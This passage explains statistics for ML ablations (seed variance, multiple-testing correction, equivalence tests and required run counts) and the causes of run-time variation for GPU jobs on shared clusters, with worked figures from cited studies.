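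Nondeterminism also limits the correlation between runs that share a seed. In Pham and colleagues' experiments with a large image classifier, fixing all seeds reduced the standard deviation only from 0.8 to 0.7 points. If we take those figures at face value, the seed explained 1 − 0.7²/0.8², or about 23%, of the variance, so even two runs of the same network on the same seed would have a correlation of only about 0.23.

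A fault in the code can also weaken pairing. *Silent Reward and Environment Defects in EV Charging Simulation Benchmarks* (2026) examines an electric-vehicle charging simulator in which the code for station failures drew random numbers from the same stream as other parts of the program, so stations failed at different times in runs with the same seed.

Authors who use paired seeds should therefore report the correlation, or at least the score for every seed. A correlation of 0.9 in one simulator does not justify assuming the same correlation for an ablation that changes the network.

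### Trying every group of three main runs

A reader who has the ten individual main scores can work out how much a three-seed mean varies by chance. Suppose the scores in the invented case are 80.8, 81.1, 81.4, 81.6, 81.9, 82.1, 82.3, 82.6, 82.9 and 83.3. The 120 possible groups of three runs have means from 81.1 to 82.9, and 28 of those means differ from the ten-seed mean by at least half a point. A half-point drop in a three-seed ablation could therefore easily be due to chance.

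The ablated mean of 81.0 is below all 120 group means, but chance could still produce such a gap more often than once in 120 attempts. Each group is part of the ten runs it is compared with, which keeps its mean close to theirs. The group means have a standard deviation of 0.39 around the ten-seed mean, whereas the mean of three new runs would differ from it with a standard deviation of about 0.53.

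A permutation test corrects for this by including the ablated runs in the shuffle. If the component makes no difference, any three of the 13 scores are equally likely to be the ablated ones, and there are 286 ways to choose three. If the ablated scores are 80.7, 81.0 and 81.3, 17 of the 286 choices give a gap at least as large as the observed one, in either direction, so p ≈ 0.06, the same as in the pooled t-test.

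The subset check is still a quick way to spot differences that are too small to interpret. It needs only the main runs, so it works even when the ablation has a single run, in which case the reader compares the ablated score with the ten individual scores. Like borrowing, it assumes that the ablated version is about as stable as the full method.

### Adding seeds where a claim depends on them

Few projects have the compute to run ten seeds for every ablation, but most ablation rows don't support a claim that anyone will rely on. The extra runs should go to the rows that support statements in the abstract or conclusion.

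In the invented case, any extra runs should also go to the ablated version rather than the full method. With only three ablated runs, the standard error of the difference can't fall below 0.8/√3, or about 0.46, however many times the author runs the full method. By the seed-count formula, detecting a one-point difference with this much noise takes about ten runs of each version, so the ablation needs about seven more.

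The author should fix the number of extra runs beforehand. Adding seeds until the difference becomes significant makes a false positive more likely. With five evenly spaced tests of a growing sample, the false-positive rate rises from 5% to about 14%. Before any run started, Reveron-Fonseca wrote a plan file specifying three named pilot seeds and 27 more from a random-number generator with a stated starting value, skipping repeats. Fixing the seeds in advance also prevents an author from replacing an unlucky one.

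The soft-prompt paper shows how much can be learned from a few extra seeds. It tested six ways of ordering the image, the trained tokens and the text, with one run per order on each of nine datasets. The score was mean average precision, a measure of detection quality from 0 to 100. The best order averaged 12.4, the second-best 9.6, and the model without trained tokens 8.9.

*Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* then trained the winner with two more seeds. It reports a standard deviation that averages 28% of the mean across the eight datasets where scores were not close to zero. Averaging its results over all nine datasets gives 8.7 and 9.1 for the new seeds. With both seeds, the winner did about as well as the untrained model and worse than its closest rival, which scored 9.6.

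One dataset may exaggerate the drop, because the paper mentions different image-size settings for its runs. Without that dataset, the winning order averages 10.4, 8.1 and 7.8 with its three seeds, compared with 6.5 for the untrained model and 8.5 for the best rival order. The trained tokens then seem to help, but only one seed supports the claim that this order is the best.

We should expect such a drop, since the best of six noisy results is usually partly lucky. The other orders' single runs are noisy too, so the two extra seeds don't show that another order is better. A fair check would run the winner and its closest rivals on the same new seeds and leave out the seed used to pick the winner.

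The paper advises readers to treat differences below about 1 point on a single dataset as ties. That threshold is too low. Even on the dataset with the smallest standard deviation, 0.84 points, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 1.2 points. On the dataset with the largest, the standard deviation of that difference is almost 11 points.

### The rule of twice the pooled deviation

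Some authors use a simple rule instead of a test. Hashemi and colleagues trained every model with three seeds and called a difference significant only if it exceeded twice the pooled standard deviation, s. This rule is stricter with more seeds. With n runs of each version, the standard error of the difference is s√(2/n), so a difference of 2s corresponds to t = 2/√(2/n) = √(2n).

| Seeds per version | t at the threshold | p at the threshold |
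|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.00 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 2.45 | 0.07 |
| 5 | 3.16 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 4.47 | 0.0003 |

The rule is slightly more lenient than a 5% test at three seeds but far too strict at ten, because it doesn't allow for the greater precision of means over more runs. With ten seeds, a difference of 0.94 standard deviations would be significant at the 5% level.

The pooled standard deviation can also be calculated in different ways. For two groups of equal size, it is normally √[(s₁² + s₂²)/2]. Hashemi and colleagues' ratios for clustering scores match this formula, but several of their other ratios match √(s₁² + s₂²), which is 1.41 times as large. With the larger value, the rule corresponds to p ≈ 0.03 at three seeds.

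The choice of formula affects one of their verdicts. A model with two internal dimensions had an interpolation error of 0.120 ± 0.001, and one with five had 0.136 ± 0.010. They report a gap of 1.6 pooled deviations and treat it as not significant. The normal formula gives about 2.2, which exceeds their threshold for significance, while Welch's test gives p ≈ 0.11. Reporting a t-test or a confidence interval for the difference avoids this ambiguity.

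A rule about means can also miss an important change in the spread of scores. Hashemi and colleagues removed a loss term from their model, which learns to represent the shapes of ink droplets. The model's score for predicting a droplet's shape from the printer settings changed from 0.868 ± 0.010 to 0.748 ± 0.142. The gap between the means is only 1.2 pooled deviations, so it fails the rule. But the standard deviation grew 14-fold, and a test of equal variances gives p ≈ 0.01 if the scores are normally distributed. Removing the term may have made training less reliable, which a few more seeds could confirm.

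### Ten rows, ten chances of a false finding

Suppose an author runs an ablation on ten components, none of which makes a difference, and tests each at the 5% level. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one component appears to matter is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

The rows are all compared with the same runs of the full method, so their errors are correlated. If those runs scored high by chance, every component looks more useful than it is. The correlation makes the chance of at least one false finding somewhat lower than 40%, but it also means that false findings tend to occur together.

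The largest drop in such a table is especially likely to be exaggerated. With a standard deviation of 0.8 and three seeds per row, the worst of ten ablations that have no real effect will score an average of 0.7 points below the full method. The one-point drop in the invented case would therefore be weaker evidence if it were the largest of ten than if it were the only ablation in the paper.

Holm's method keeps the chance of any false finding below 5%. The author sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, multiplies the smallest by the number of tests, the next by one fewer, and so on, and stops at the first result above 0.05. Holm's method never detects less than the Bonferroni correction and often detects more.

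Evaluating one ablation on several metrics also means running several significance tests. In Zhang and colleagues' three-seed experiment, the extra loss term raised average precision for detecting gaze shifts by 1.9 points (p = 0.04) and the F1 score for the same task by 1.1 points (p = 0.17). It also reduced the error in locating the gaze on two datasets (p = 0.005 and p = 0.007).

Holm's method turns these four p-values into 0.08, 0.17, 0.02 and 0.02. The improvement in locating the gaze remains statistically significant, but neither detection result is significant. The correction is somewhat too strict because the metrics are related, so the detection gain may well be real, but three seeds are not enough to establish it.

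Correcting for many tests can also make a significant result impossible with too few seeds. *Silent Reward and Environment Defects in EV Charging Simulation Benchmarks* used seven paired seeds to check whether fixing the random-number fault changed the result of an earlier ablation. It ran eight Wilcoxon signed-rank tests, which rank the paired differences by size and compare the positive ones with the negative ones. None was significant after Holm's correction.

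None of the differences could have been significant after correction. With seven pairs, the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/2⁷, or 0.016, which occurs when all seven differences have the same sign. The correction multiplies this by eight, giving 0.125. The experiment needed at least nine seeds for even a perfectly consistent result to be significant. The smallest uncorrected p-value was 0.22, so no result would have been significant without the correction either.

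### Three seeds against a hundred

*Sequential Bootstrap for Out-of-Bag Error Estimation* (Peng, 2025) compares patterns found with three seeds against results from 100. It studies bagging, which trains many decision trees on random resamples of the data and averages their predictions. Peng changed one detail, fixing the number of distinct examples in each resample, and measured the effect on 57 combinations of dataset and metric. Each comparison used 100 paired seeds, and the three-seed results came from seeds 1, 25 and 50.

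Some patterns seen over three seeds disappeared over 100. On one artificial dataset, the change appeared to reduce a measure of the trees' instability by an average of 0.047 over the three seeds, but over 100 seeds the measure rose by an average of 0.004 (p = 0.27). The pattern reversed on a different dataset, where the same measure rose by 0.008 over three seeds but fell by 0.0035 over 100 (p = 0.014).

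Peng's main example of a reversal is less convincing. On a dataset of Boston house prices, the change raised the error of a second model trained on the trees' predictions by 0.21 over 100 seeds (p = 0.0005). Peng writes that the three seeds would have suggested a slight improvement, but their average difference was +0.17, close to the 100-seed result. The individual differences were −0.19, −0.05 and +0.75, so the three seeds would have suggested an improvement only to someone who counted how many improved instead of averaging them.

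An average with the wrong sign would not have been surprising, though. The effect on the Boston data is about a third of the standard deviation of the paired differences. If these differences are normally distributed, an average over three seeds has the wrong sign about 28% of the time.

Six of the 57 comparisons had p-values below 0.05, when chance alone would produce about three. But some of the metrics nearly duplicate each other, so the six come from only four separate effects. After Holm's correction for all 57 comparisons, only the Boston result remains significant.

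## Can a few runs show that a component makes no difference?

A few noisy runs usually can't show that a component makes no difference, because their results are consistent with both no effect and a sizeable one. Suppose another ablation in the invented case scores 81.8 ± 0.8 over three seeds, while the full method scores 82.0 ± 0.8 over ten. The gap is only 0.2 points (p ≈ 0.7), but the 95% interval for the component's contribution runs from −1.0 to 1.4 points, so these runs don't rule out a sizeable effect. Even if the component added a full point, a t-test on ten and three runs would fail to detect it about 60% of the time.

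Fewer runs make a non-significant result more likely. This is normally a handicap, but it helps an author who wants to show that a method using less compute is "on par" with the baseline. Ablation tables are prone to the same problem because authors often run ablations fewer times than the main experiment.

Pawel, Heyard and colleagues (2024), in *Replication of null results*, re-examined 15 findings of "no effect" that a large cancer research project had repeated. The project counted a replication as successful if both the original and the repeat were non-significant, and 11 of the 15 met that standard. Pawel and colleagues instead checked whether both studies excluded effects larger than 0.74 standard deviations, a generous limit. Only four pairs did, and the other 11 were inconclusive.

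*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) examined a small sample of 16 published claims that a compressed model performs as well as the original. None came with a preset limit on how large a difference would still count as equal, and five came with too little information for a numerical check. Singh does not call any of the claims false.

### Testing for equivalence

In an ordinary test, the researcher assumes that the true difference is zero and checks whether the data contradict this. In an equivalence test, the researcher assumes that the difference is large and checks whether the data contradict that. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, describe the usual procedure, called two one-sided tests:

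1. Before the experiment, fix an equivalence margin δ, below which a difference is too small to matter.
2. Test whether the true difference is above −δ, using t = (measured difference + δ) / standard error.
3. Test whether it is below +δ, using t = (measured difference − δ) / standard error.
4. Declare equivalence only if both tests give p < 0.05.

Passing both one-sided tests at the 5% level is the same as requiring the whole 90% confidence interval to lie between −δ and +δ. The interval is 90% because each test leaves 5% in one tail. The true difference can't lie beyond both limits at once, so the false-positive rate is still at most 5%. Krishnamachari recommends a 95% interval, which is stricter than necessary for a 5% test.

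With a margin of one point, the invented ablation fails to show equivalence. The first test gives t = 2.3 and p ≈ 0.02, so the component probably doesn't lower the score by a point or more. The second gives t = −1.5 and p ≈ 0.08, so the component could still raise the score by a point or more. The 90% interval runs from −0.7 to 1.1, which extends past the margin.

The result is therefore neither significantly different from zero nor statistically equivalent to it. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) calls this outcome "undetermined". A very precise experiment can have the opposite outcome, detecting a difference and also showing that it is too small to matter.

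With few runs, even a perfect tie may not be enough. If both versions have the same mean and the same sample standard deviation s, the 90% interval still has a certain width, and the margin has to exceed half of it:

| Runs of each version | Smallest margin that a perfect tie can pass |
|---|---|
| 2 | 2.92s |
| 3 | 1.74s |
| 5 | 1.18s |
| 10 | 0.78s |
| 20 | 0.53s |

If the standard deviation between runs is 0.8 points, three runs of each version cannot establish that the two are equivalent within one point, even if their average scores are the same. The margin would have to be at least 1.4 points.

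### How many runs equivalence takes

After an experiment by Knopov proved inconclusive, Knopov and Shvai (2026) worked out the required number of runs in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*. The experiment compared two ways of training an image model to recognise unfamiliar kinds of image, with two runs of each. The score was the AUROC, the probability that the model rates a random unfamiliar image as more unusual than a random familiar one. The means differed by 0.0056, within the equivalence margin of 0.01, but the 90% interval for the difference ran from −0.032 to 0.043, beyond the margin in both directions.

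Their model divides the variance of one run's score, τ², into two parts. The run-level variance σ² comes from real differences between trained models, and the item-level variance v comes from the limited number of test examples. If every run has its own test sample, the difference between two means of n runs has variance 2(σ² + v)/n. More runs reduce the contribution of both parts, but a larger test set reduces only v. In Knopov's experiment, v was about 14% of the estimated variance, so even an unlimited test set would have saved few runs.

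Most benchmarks score every run on the same test set. The observed variance between runs then already includes the relevant item noise, so the researcher should use that variance alone as τ². Any equivalence shown this way applies only to that test set.

To find n, suppose that the true difference is zero. The measured difference then has standard error τ√(2/n), and the test declares equivalence if it falls at least z₁₋α standard errors inside both limits. For this to happen with probability π, the failures must split evenly between the two sides, which gives:

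n ≥ 2τ²(z₁₋α + z₍₁₊π₎/₂)² / δ²

With α = 0.05 and π = 0.8, the two z-values are 1.645 and 1.282. Knopov's experiment had τ ≈ 0.008 and δ = 0.01, so each method needs about 11 runs (n ≥ 2 × 0.64 × 2.926²). Replacing the normal distribution with Student's t raises this to 12.

In a simulation based on the same estimates, two runs of each method were enough to show equivalence only about 3% of the time, although the methods were identical. With so few runs, the experiment was almost certain to be inconclusive.

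The estimate of twelve runs also assumes no true difference, which is the best case. If the true difference were 0.0056, as observed, a test with twelve runs would succeed only 36% of the time, and reaching 80% power would take about 42 runs. Halving the margin to 0.005 would take 45 runs even for identical methods.

The estimate of τ is very uncertain because it comes from four runs in total. Knopov and Shvai calculate that the required number of runs per method could be from 4 to 3,542. The upper figure relies on an approximation that they had not verified. If the two methods have equal variance and normal scores, an exact calculation gives a range of 4 to about 430, which is still too wide for planning.

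An author who wants to drop a component can use a non-inferiority test, which may need fewer runs because it only has to rule out a meaningful loss in performance. With the same τ and δ and no true difference, this test reaches 80% power with about nine runs of each version instead of 12.

### Checking the formula with a thousand seeds

Knopov and Shvai simulated 270 combinations of noise, run count, average score and true difference. With at least five runs and a predicted power of at least 20%, the formula was never off by more than 2.5 percentage points. It was unreliable with two or three runs, so they advise using five runs whenever the formula gives a smaller number.

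They also used a public collection of 1,000 small networks trained on CIFAR-10 with different seeds. Accuracy averaged 49%, with a standard deviation of 1.36 points and a tail of unusually bad runs. They repeatedly drew two separate groups from this collection and compared them as if they came from different methods, knowing that the method was the same. For a margin of 1.73 points, the formula gives 12 runs per group and predicts that the test will find the groups equivalent in 83% of draws. The test did so in 79%.

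A second collection, MultiBERTs, contains 25 copies of BERT, each pretrained from a different seed. Under the formula, showing equivalence within one accuracy point requires five runs per method on SST-2, a sentiment task, but 636 on RTE, where fine-tuning is unstable and the standard deviation is 6.1 points. Even a five-point margin on RTE would require 27 runs.

The comparisons between real methods show that few runs are sometimes enough:

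| Comparison | Pairs of runs | Difference in accuracy points (90% interval) | Equivalent within 1 point? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two optimisers, CIFAR-10 | 10 | −0.02 (−0.80 to 0.77) | yes |
| Two learning rates, MNLI | 25 | 0.40 (0.28 to 0.52) | yes |
| Two learning rates, SST-2 | 25 | 0.84 (0.67 to 1.01) | undecided |
| Two learning rates, RTE | 25 | 9.8 (7.4 to 12.3) | no |

Knopov and Shvai then repeated the tests on smaller subsets of these pairs. For the optimisers, only 3% of three-pair subsets showed equivalence. For the learning rates on MNLI, a sentence-comparison task with very stable scores, 67% of three-pair subsets and 99% of five-pair subsets did. The MNLI difference is also clearly above zero, so the learning rate has a real effect that is smaller than the equivalence margin.

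Researchers who don't know τ can run a pilot, but a small pilot often underestimates it. When Knopov and Shvai used five pilot runs of each method to plan experiments on the CIFAR-10 collection, the main experiments reached only 60% to 66% power instead of the planned 80%. Planning with the upper 80% confidence limit of the pilot variance raised power to between 78% and 80%. With five runs of each method, that limit is about 1.7 times the pilot variance.

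A small experiment can also miss occasional failed runs, so the test may declare two versions equivalent even though one of them sometimes collapses.

### Tests that leave out the seeds

Many papers calculate a confidence interval by resampling test examples while keeping the trained models fixed. Knopov and Shvai simulated this method with a seed-to-seed standard deviation of 0.01 in AUROC. The nominal 95% intervals contained the true difference between the methods being compared only about 53% of the time, and adding runs didn't help. Such an interval is valid only for comparing those trained models.

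Resampling both runs and test examples works better, but still not well with very few runs. In the same simulation, its intervals contained the true difference 84% of the time with two runs of each method and about 95% of the time with eight.

Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts*, trained language models in which a router sends each word fragment to a few of many small subnetworks. They trained five versions of the router with three seeds each and concluded that all ten pairs of versions were equivalent within 1 point of perplexity. Their test resampled 50 batches of validation text but not the training runs.

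Their conclusion also holds under a stricter test. They report the score for every seed, and all ten pairs still pass two one-sided Welch tests on those scores, with a largest p-value of about 0.03. Three seeds are enough here because the standard deviations are only 0.03 to 0.25 points.

The one-point margin is less convincing. With a margin of 0.5 points, only two of the ten pairs pass. One point is also about 3% of the models' perplexity, yet Ternovtsii and Bilak describe a standard router's 1.2% advantage as its true advantage. If a 1.2% difference is worth reporting, a 3% margin seems too wide to support a claim that the choice between the five versions doesn't matter.

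### Is the margin arbitrary?

An author can declare almost any two methods equivalent by choosing a wide enough margin. Campbell and Gustafson (2018), in *What to make of equivalence testing with a post-specified margin?*, explain that a very small margin leaves the test with little power, while a very large one makes the claim meaningless. Koobs and Koning (2026), in *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins*, argue that researchers can rarely justify a margin objectively.

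The usual reply is that the author should base the margin on practical consequences and must fix it before seeing the results. In Knopov's experiment, one training method was more complicated than the other, and a gain below 0.01 seemed too small to justify the extra work. Other people might choose a different margin, but they can see the reason for this one and disagree with it. Knopov and Shvai acknowledge that the original study adopted this margin only at the analysis stage, so it illustrates the reasoning but is not a model of good practice.

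Noise between seeds is a poor basis for choosing the margin within which two results count as equivalent, because a noisier experiment would then get a wider margin. *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning* (2026), which studies how to make image classifiers forget a class, set a margin of 5 percentage points in advance, partly because results varied by 3 to 4 points between seeds. Its other reason was that a difference of 5 points would not matter to an attacker, and a reason of that kind can justify a margin.

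The margin also has to be smaller than the effect the author wants to rule out. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a paper on the limits of step-by-step reasoning in language models, found two conditions equivalent within 5 points over three paired runs. But 5 points was also the threshold for the effect it was looking for. The paper acknowledges that its result is compatible with an effect of that size and calls the equivalence claim only suggestive.

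Koobs and Koning propose reporting a limit instead of fixing a margin. The limit is calculated from the data, and the true effect stays within it with a stated probability. Readers can then compare the limit with whatever difference matters to them. This seems the better option for most ablations, because few authors choose a margin before running them.

### What an author with three runs can write

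A report of the invented ablation could say: "Removing the component lowered the mean score by 0.2 points (ten runs with it, three without; 90% interval for its contribution, −0.7 to 1.1). We cannot exclude a gain of about one point." This is more useful than "no significant difference", and it doesn't require an equivalence margin. Showing equivalence within one point with 80% power would take about 15 ablated runs alongside the existing ten of the full method.

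*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), a study of what changes when researchers replace the language model that grades answers, uses similar wording. It reports the smallest margin each result would pass, but calls this margin an "exclusion bound" because it is calculated from the data. If the bound is wider than any reasonable margin, the study treats the result as inconclusive.

*Silent Reward and Environment Defects in EV Charging Simulation Benchmarks* describes the lack of significant results in its seven-seed ablation as "insufficient evidence" of an effect, "nothing stronger".

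An author can still reasonably drop the component after three runs if no large loss appeared and a small one would be acceptable, as long as they don't present the decision as proof that the component does nothing.

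## Why does the same job take different times on a shared cluster?

A job's run time on a shared cluster depends on which GPUs the scheduler assigns and on what other users are doing at the time. Even among GPUs of the same model, the fastest and slowest in a cluster often differ by 5% to 15%. For jobs spread over many machines, network traffic can matter far more. In one case below, the slowest runs took 2.6 times as long as the fastest.

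Wall-clock time begins only when the scheduler launches a job, so run time excludes time in the queue. Users may care more about how long they wait after submitting a job, but that depends largely on how busy the cluster is and on their priority.

### Different GPU models

On a cluster with different GPU models, the GPU model can make the largest difference to a job's run time. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) finds that the speed of 16-bit calculations doubled every 1.43 years, while memory size and bandwidth (the rate at which a GPU can read and write its own memory) doubled only every 3.3 to 3.4 years. At those rates, a GPU released three years after another does 16-bit calculations about 4.3 times as fast but has less than twice the bandwidth. A job that mostly multiplies large matrices therefore gains much more from the newer GPU than one that mostly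 moves data, so no single factor converts run times between two GPU models for every job.

Official specifications don't reliably predict how fast a GPU will run. *ShuntServe* (2026), which presents a system for running language models on rented GPUs of different types, reports first trying to predict speeds from these specifications. Nvidia rates its L4 GPU at 121 trillion 16-bit operations per second, but the measured speed was about 55 trillion.

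Which of two GPUs is faster can depend on the power limit, which users often can't change. *Architectural Trade-offs in the Energy-Efficient Era* (Ujeniya, Eitzinger and colleagues, 2026) compared Nvidia's H100 and H200 under different power limits. The two have the same peak calculating speed, but the H200's memory is faster and uses more power, which leaves less for calculation. On an image model, the H100 was faster at low power limits and the H200 at high ones, with almost no difference at 400 watts.

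### Why identical GPUs run at different speeds

Nominally identical GPUs differ slightly because manufacturing is imperfect. Some chips leak more current or need a higher voltage, so they use more power at the same clock speed. The power that a chip uses to switch its transistors is roughly:

power ≈ C × V² × f

Here C is the capacitance that the chip charges and discharges, V is the voltage and f is the clock frequency. Leakage adds to this power.

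Every GPU has a power limit, and a controller on the GPU adjusts the voltage and clock frequency to stay below it. During a heavy calculation, power rises with frequency until it reaches the limit, and the controller then lowers the frequency to bring the power back down. A chip that needs more power at a given frequency reaches the limit at a lower frequency, so it does the same work more slowly.

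Sinha, Guliani and colleagues (2022), in *Not All GPUs Are Created Equal*, recorded different run times for the same matrix multiplication on two Nvidia V100 GPUs, each with a 300-watt power limit. One ran at a median of 1,440 MHz and the other at 1,327 MHz. They drew almost the same power and had the same average temperature, but the second took 8% longer. The difference in clock speed accounts for nearly all of the extra time.

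Thermal throttling can also lower a GPU's clock speed. In *PRISM*, Golden, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) logged why the clock speed changed while a GPU repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times. Thermal limits set in software accounted for 76% of the changes.

Under a stricter power limit, the performance of GPUs of the same model varies more. On a small cluster of 12 V100s, Sinha and colleagues found a spread of 9% at 300 watts and 18% at 150 watts. Jobs that depend mainly on memory are affected much less. In Ujeniya and colleagues' tests, the H100 kept its full memory bandwidth even when they cut its power limit from 700 to 200 watts.

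Power draw also depends on the numbers in the matrices. Ujeniya and colleagues found differences of up to 100 watts between random and constant data, because random data makes more transistors switch. A speed test that fills its matrices with a constant may therefore miss a slowdown that real data would cause.

### Five clusters and 18,800 hours

Sinha and colleagues' study was the first detailed look at this problem across large GPU clusters. They collected over 18,800 hours of data from more than 90% of the GPUs in five clusters at US laboratories and universities. Their main test multiplied two large matrices 100 times, after a warm-up run. These are the spreads they found:

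| Cluster | GPUs | Cooling | Spread in run time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summit | 27,648 Nvidia V100 | water | 8% |
| Longhorn | 416 Nvidia V100 | air | 9% |
| Frontera | 360 Nvidia RTX 5000 | mineral oil | 5% |
| Corona | 328 AMD MI60 | air | 7% |
| Vortex | 216 Nvidia V100 | water | 9% |

Water cooling narrowed the range of GPU temperatures, but the water-cooled V100s varied in speed about as much as the air-cooled ones.

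Most pairs of GPUs are closer in speed than these figures suggest. Sinha and colleagues calculated variation as the distance between the ends of a box plot's whiskers, which exclude outliers, divided by the median. If speeds are normally distributed, that range covers 99.3% of GPUs and equals 5.4 standard deviations. A variation of 8% then means a standard deviation of about 1.5%, and two GPUs picked at random differ by about 1.7% on average.

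Outliers can be up to 1.5 times slower than the median GPU, and some may have had faulty equipment around them. After Sinha and colleagues reported two very slow GPUs in one Frontera cabinet, the operators marked the pump that stirs the cooling oil there for investigation.

The spread also depended on the program. On Longhorn, training the image classifier ResNet-50 on four GPUs gave a spread of 22%, the largest in the study, and training it on one GPU gave 14%. Pretraining BERT gave 8%. Two programs that depend mainly on memory, a molecular simulation and an algorithm for ranking web pages, varied by only about 1%.

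Sinha and colleagues conclude that a program's run time varies more when it calculates more intensively. The two memory-bound programs fit this pattern, but ResNet-50 does not. It used the GPU's calculating units only about half as heavily as the matrix test, yet the spread in its run times was more than twice as large.

The power limit doesn't explain ResNet-50's spread either. Most GPUs ran it at their maximum clock speed of 1,530 MHz, and the time per training step was unrelated to clock speed. Some of the slowest GPUs ran at full clock speed while drawing as little as 76 watts. This suggests they spent much of their time waiting, perhaps for data or for another GPU in the same job, but the study did not establish the cause.

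### Newer GPUs and rented clusters

Newer GPUs also vary in speed. Golden and colleagues tested more than 20,000 GPUs in production data centres, from the V100 to the H200. Matrix multiplication times varied by 1.6% to 14% between devices, depending on the hardware and the test. When they repeated a test 1,000 times on one typical GPU, the times varied by 1.0% to 6.5%.

Wawdhane, Kumar and Das (2026), in *GEM*, measured how fast each of 128 Nvidia L40 GPUs could run the same language model. The fastest produced 27.7% more text per second than the slowest. This range includes any outliers, which Sinha and colleagues left out of their V100 figure, so it doesn't show that L40s vary more than V100s.

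Training speed can also differ between whole clusters. Nvidia routinely sees gaps of 8% to 12% between its partners' clusters and its own reference design, with identical GPUs and the same model and batch size.

A 2026 study by William & Mary, Jefferson Lab and the company Silicon Data tested 3,500 GPUs from 11 cloud providers. Press reports on the study give the largest recent figures, with performance differences of up to 34.5% and 38% between GPUs of the same model, and describe the chips themselves as the main cause. These are worst cases, and a comparison across 11 providers may mix differences between chips with differences in cooling, power settings and software.

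According to SiliconANGLE's *Seeking the Holy Grail* (2026), the main lesson of an earlier Silicon Data study was instead that performance depends on the system around the GPU. Silicon Data also has a commercial interest in the subject. Its web page for the *LLM Token Expenditure Index (SDLLMTK)* advertises a GPU benchmark and rental-price data, which are worth more to customers who believe that identical GPUs perform differently. The large spreads are plausible given the other measurements, but the evidence on their cause is weaker.

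### Waiting for the slowest GPU

When several GPUs train one model together, each usually processes its own share of a batch. They then combine their results before starting the next step. No GPU can continue until the last one has finished, so one slow GPU delays the whole job.

On Summit, 9% of the GPUs were 6% to 7% slower than the fastest. If the scheduler picks k GPUs at random, the probability that at least one is slow is 1 − 0.91ᵏ. The table also shows the effect on run times, assuming that one slow GPU makes the whole job 6.5% slower and that all other GPUs are equally fast.

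| GPUs in the job | Chance of including a slow one | Average slowdown | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 0.6% | 1.9% |
| 4 | 31% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| 8 | 53% | 3.4% | 3.2% |
| 64 | 99.8% | 6.5% | 0.3% |

Larger jobs are slower on average, but their run times don't always vary more. An eight-GPU job includes a slow GPU about half the time, so repeated runs fall into a fast group and a slow group. A 64-GPU job almost always includes one, so slow GPUs delay nearly every run.

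On Longhorn, 18% of GPUs were slow, so random placement would give 55% of four-GPU jobs at least one slow GPU. Real placement isn't random, and Sinha and colleagues put the actual figure at 40% to 50%. It is probably lower because slow GPUs are often in the same machine, so fewer jobs use them.

Very large jobs also have more places where a brief delay can occur. In a training run on more than 64,000 GPUs, Golden and colleagues measured a median step time of 19.3 seconds, but one step in 20 took 21.6 seconds or more. Compared with a run on 16,000 GPUs, the standard deviation of the time per step was about twice as large for calculation and almost three times as large for communication.

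### Other users' traffic

Jobs on different machines often share a network, and a GPU may have to wait while other users' data passes through. To study this for *The Case of the Elusive Application Performance on Production GPU Supercomputers*, Wei, Pradeep and Bhatele ran the same jobs repeatedly for about four months in 2024 and 2025. They used 64 machines of the supercomputers Perlmutter (Nvidia A100 GPUs) and Frontier (AMD GPUs). Two of their programs train AI models: nanoGPT trains a language model, and DeepCAM learns to find extreme weather in climate data.

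On Perlmutter, nanoGPT took up to 1.4 times as long as in its fastest run. On Frontier, DeepCAM took up to 2.6 times as long, and the study's most extreme outliers reached 3.2 times.

Wei and colleagues then split the run times into calculation and communication. Calculation time barely changed between fast and slow runs. Most of the difference came from communication, especially a step called Allreduce, which combines results from all GPUs. On Perlmutter, Allreduce took up to four times as long in the slowest DeepCAM runs as in the fastest, and on Frontier it took up to 24 times as long.

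This split doesn't prove that the network was the cause, because if one GPU finishes its calculations late, the others wait for it in Allreduce, and a profiler can record that wait as communication. Wei and colleagues therefore also counted how many of each job's GPUs were among the slowest 1% in the system. For MILC, a physics simulation, the correlation between this count and run time was only 0.07 on Perlmutter and 0.08 on Frontier.

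That is a weak test of the slowest-GPU effect, because with random placement 92% of the Perlmutter jobs and 99% of the Frontier jobs would include at least one such GPU, and a second or third adds little delay. The size of the slowdowns is better evidence that the network causes them. Processing speeds on Frontier differed by only about 15% across the system, far too little to make a job 2.6 times slower.

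Much of the network delay seems to come from a few heavy users. On Perlmutter, the run time of AMG2023, an equation solver, had almost no correlation (0.03) with the total number of machines that other jobs were using. Wei and colleagues then looked for users whose activity did correlate with its run time, and the number of machines these users held had a correlation of 0.55 with run time on Perlmutter and 0.60 on Frontier.

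Those two correlations are probably too high, because Wei and colleagues used the same kind of correlation to choose the users. Their more convincing evidence is that nearly all the Perlmutter runs with a 15% slowdown coincided with large jobs from one user, who was simulating materials at the atomic scale.

Where a job's machines were in the network seemed to matter less. Wei and colleagues report no relationship between run time and the number of network groups a job was spread across. But for nanoGPT on Perlmutter the correlation was 0.33, which would be unlikely to arise by chance if the 94 jobs were independent (p ≈ 0.001), so spreading a job out may have a small effect.

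Changes to the cluster's software can also affect run times. On 14 January 2025, Frontier's operators installed a network update that fixed a known fault, and AMG2023's run times became much more consistent. An author who ran one method before that date and another after it could have mistaken the update's effect for a difference between the methods.

A job on one machine avoids most of these delays, unless it reads its data over the network. Golden and colleagues found that large transfers between GPUs within a machine took almost constant time, while the slowest transfers between machines took up to ten times as long as the average.

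### Processors, storage and shared GPUs

A GPU also depends on the rest of its machine. During training, ordinary processors typically read the data from storage, decode it and prepare the next batch while the GPU works on the current one. If the two fully overlap, each step takes as long as the slower of them:

step time = max(GPU time, data-loading time)

Suppose the GPU needs 100 milliseconds per step and data loading, which runs at the same time, needs 80. Loading then adds nothing to the run time. If another user's job slows loading to 160 milliseconds, every step takes 160, although the GPU is as fast as before. A GPU twice as fast would not shorten these steps, and without the other job it would shorten them only from 100 to 80 milliseconds.

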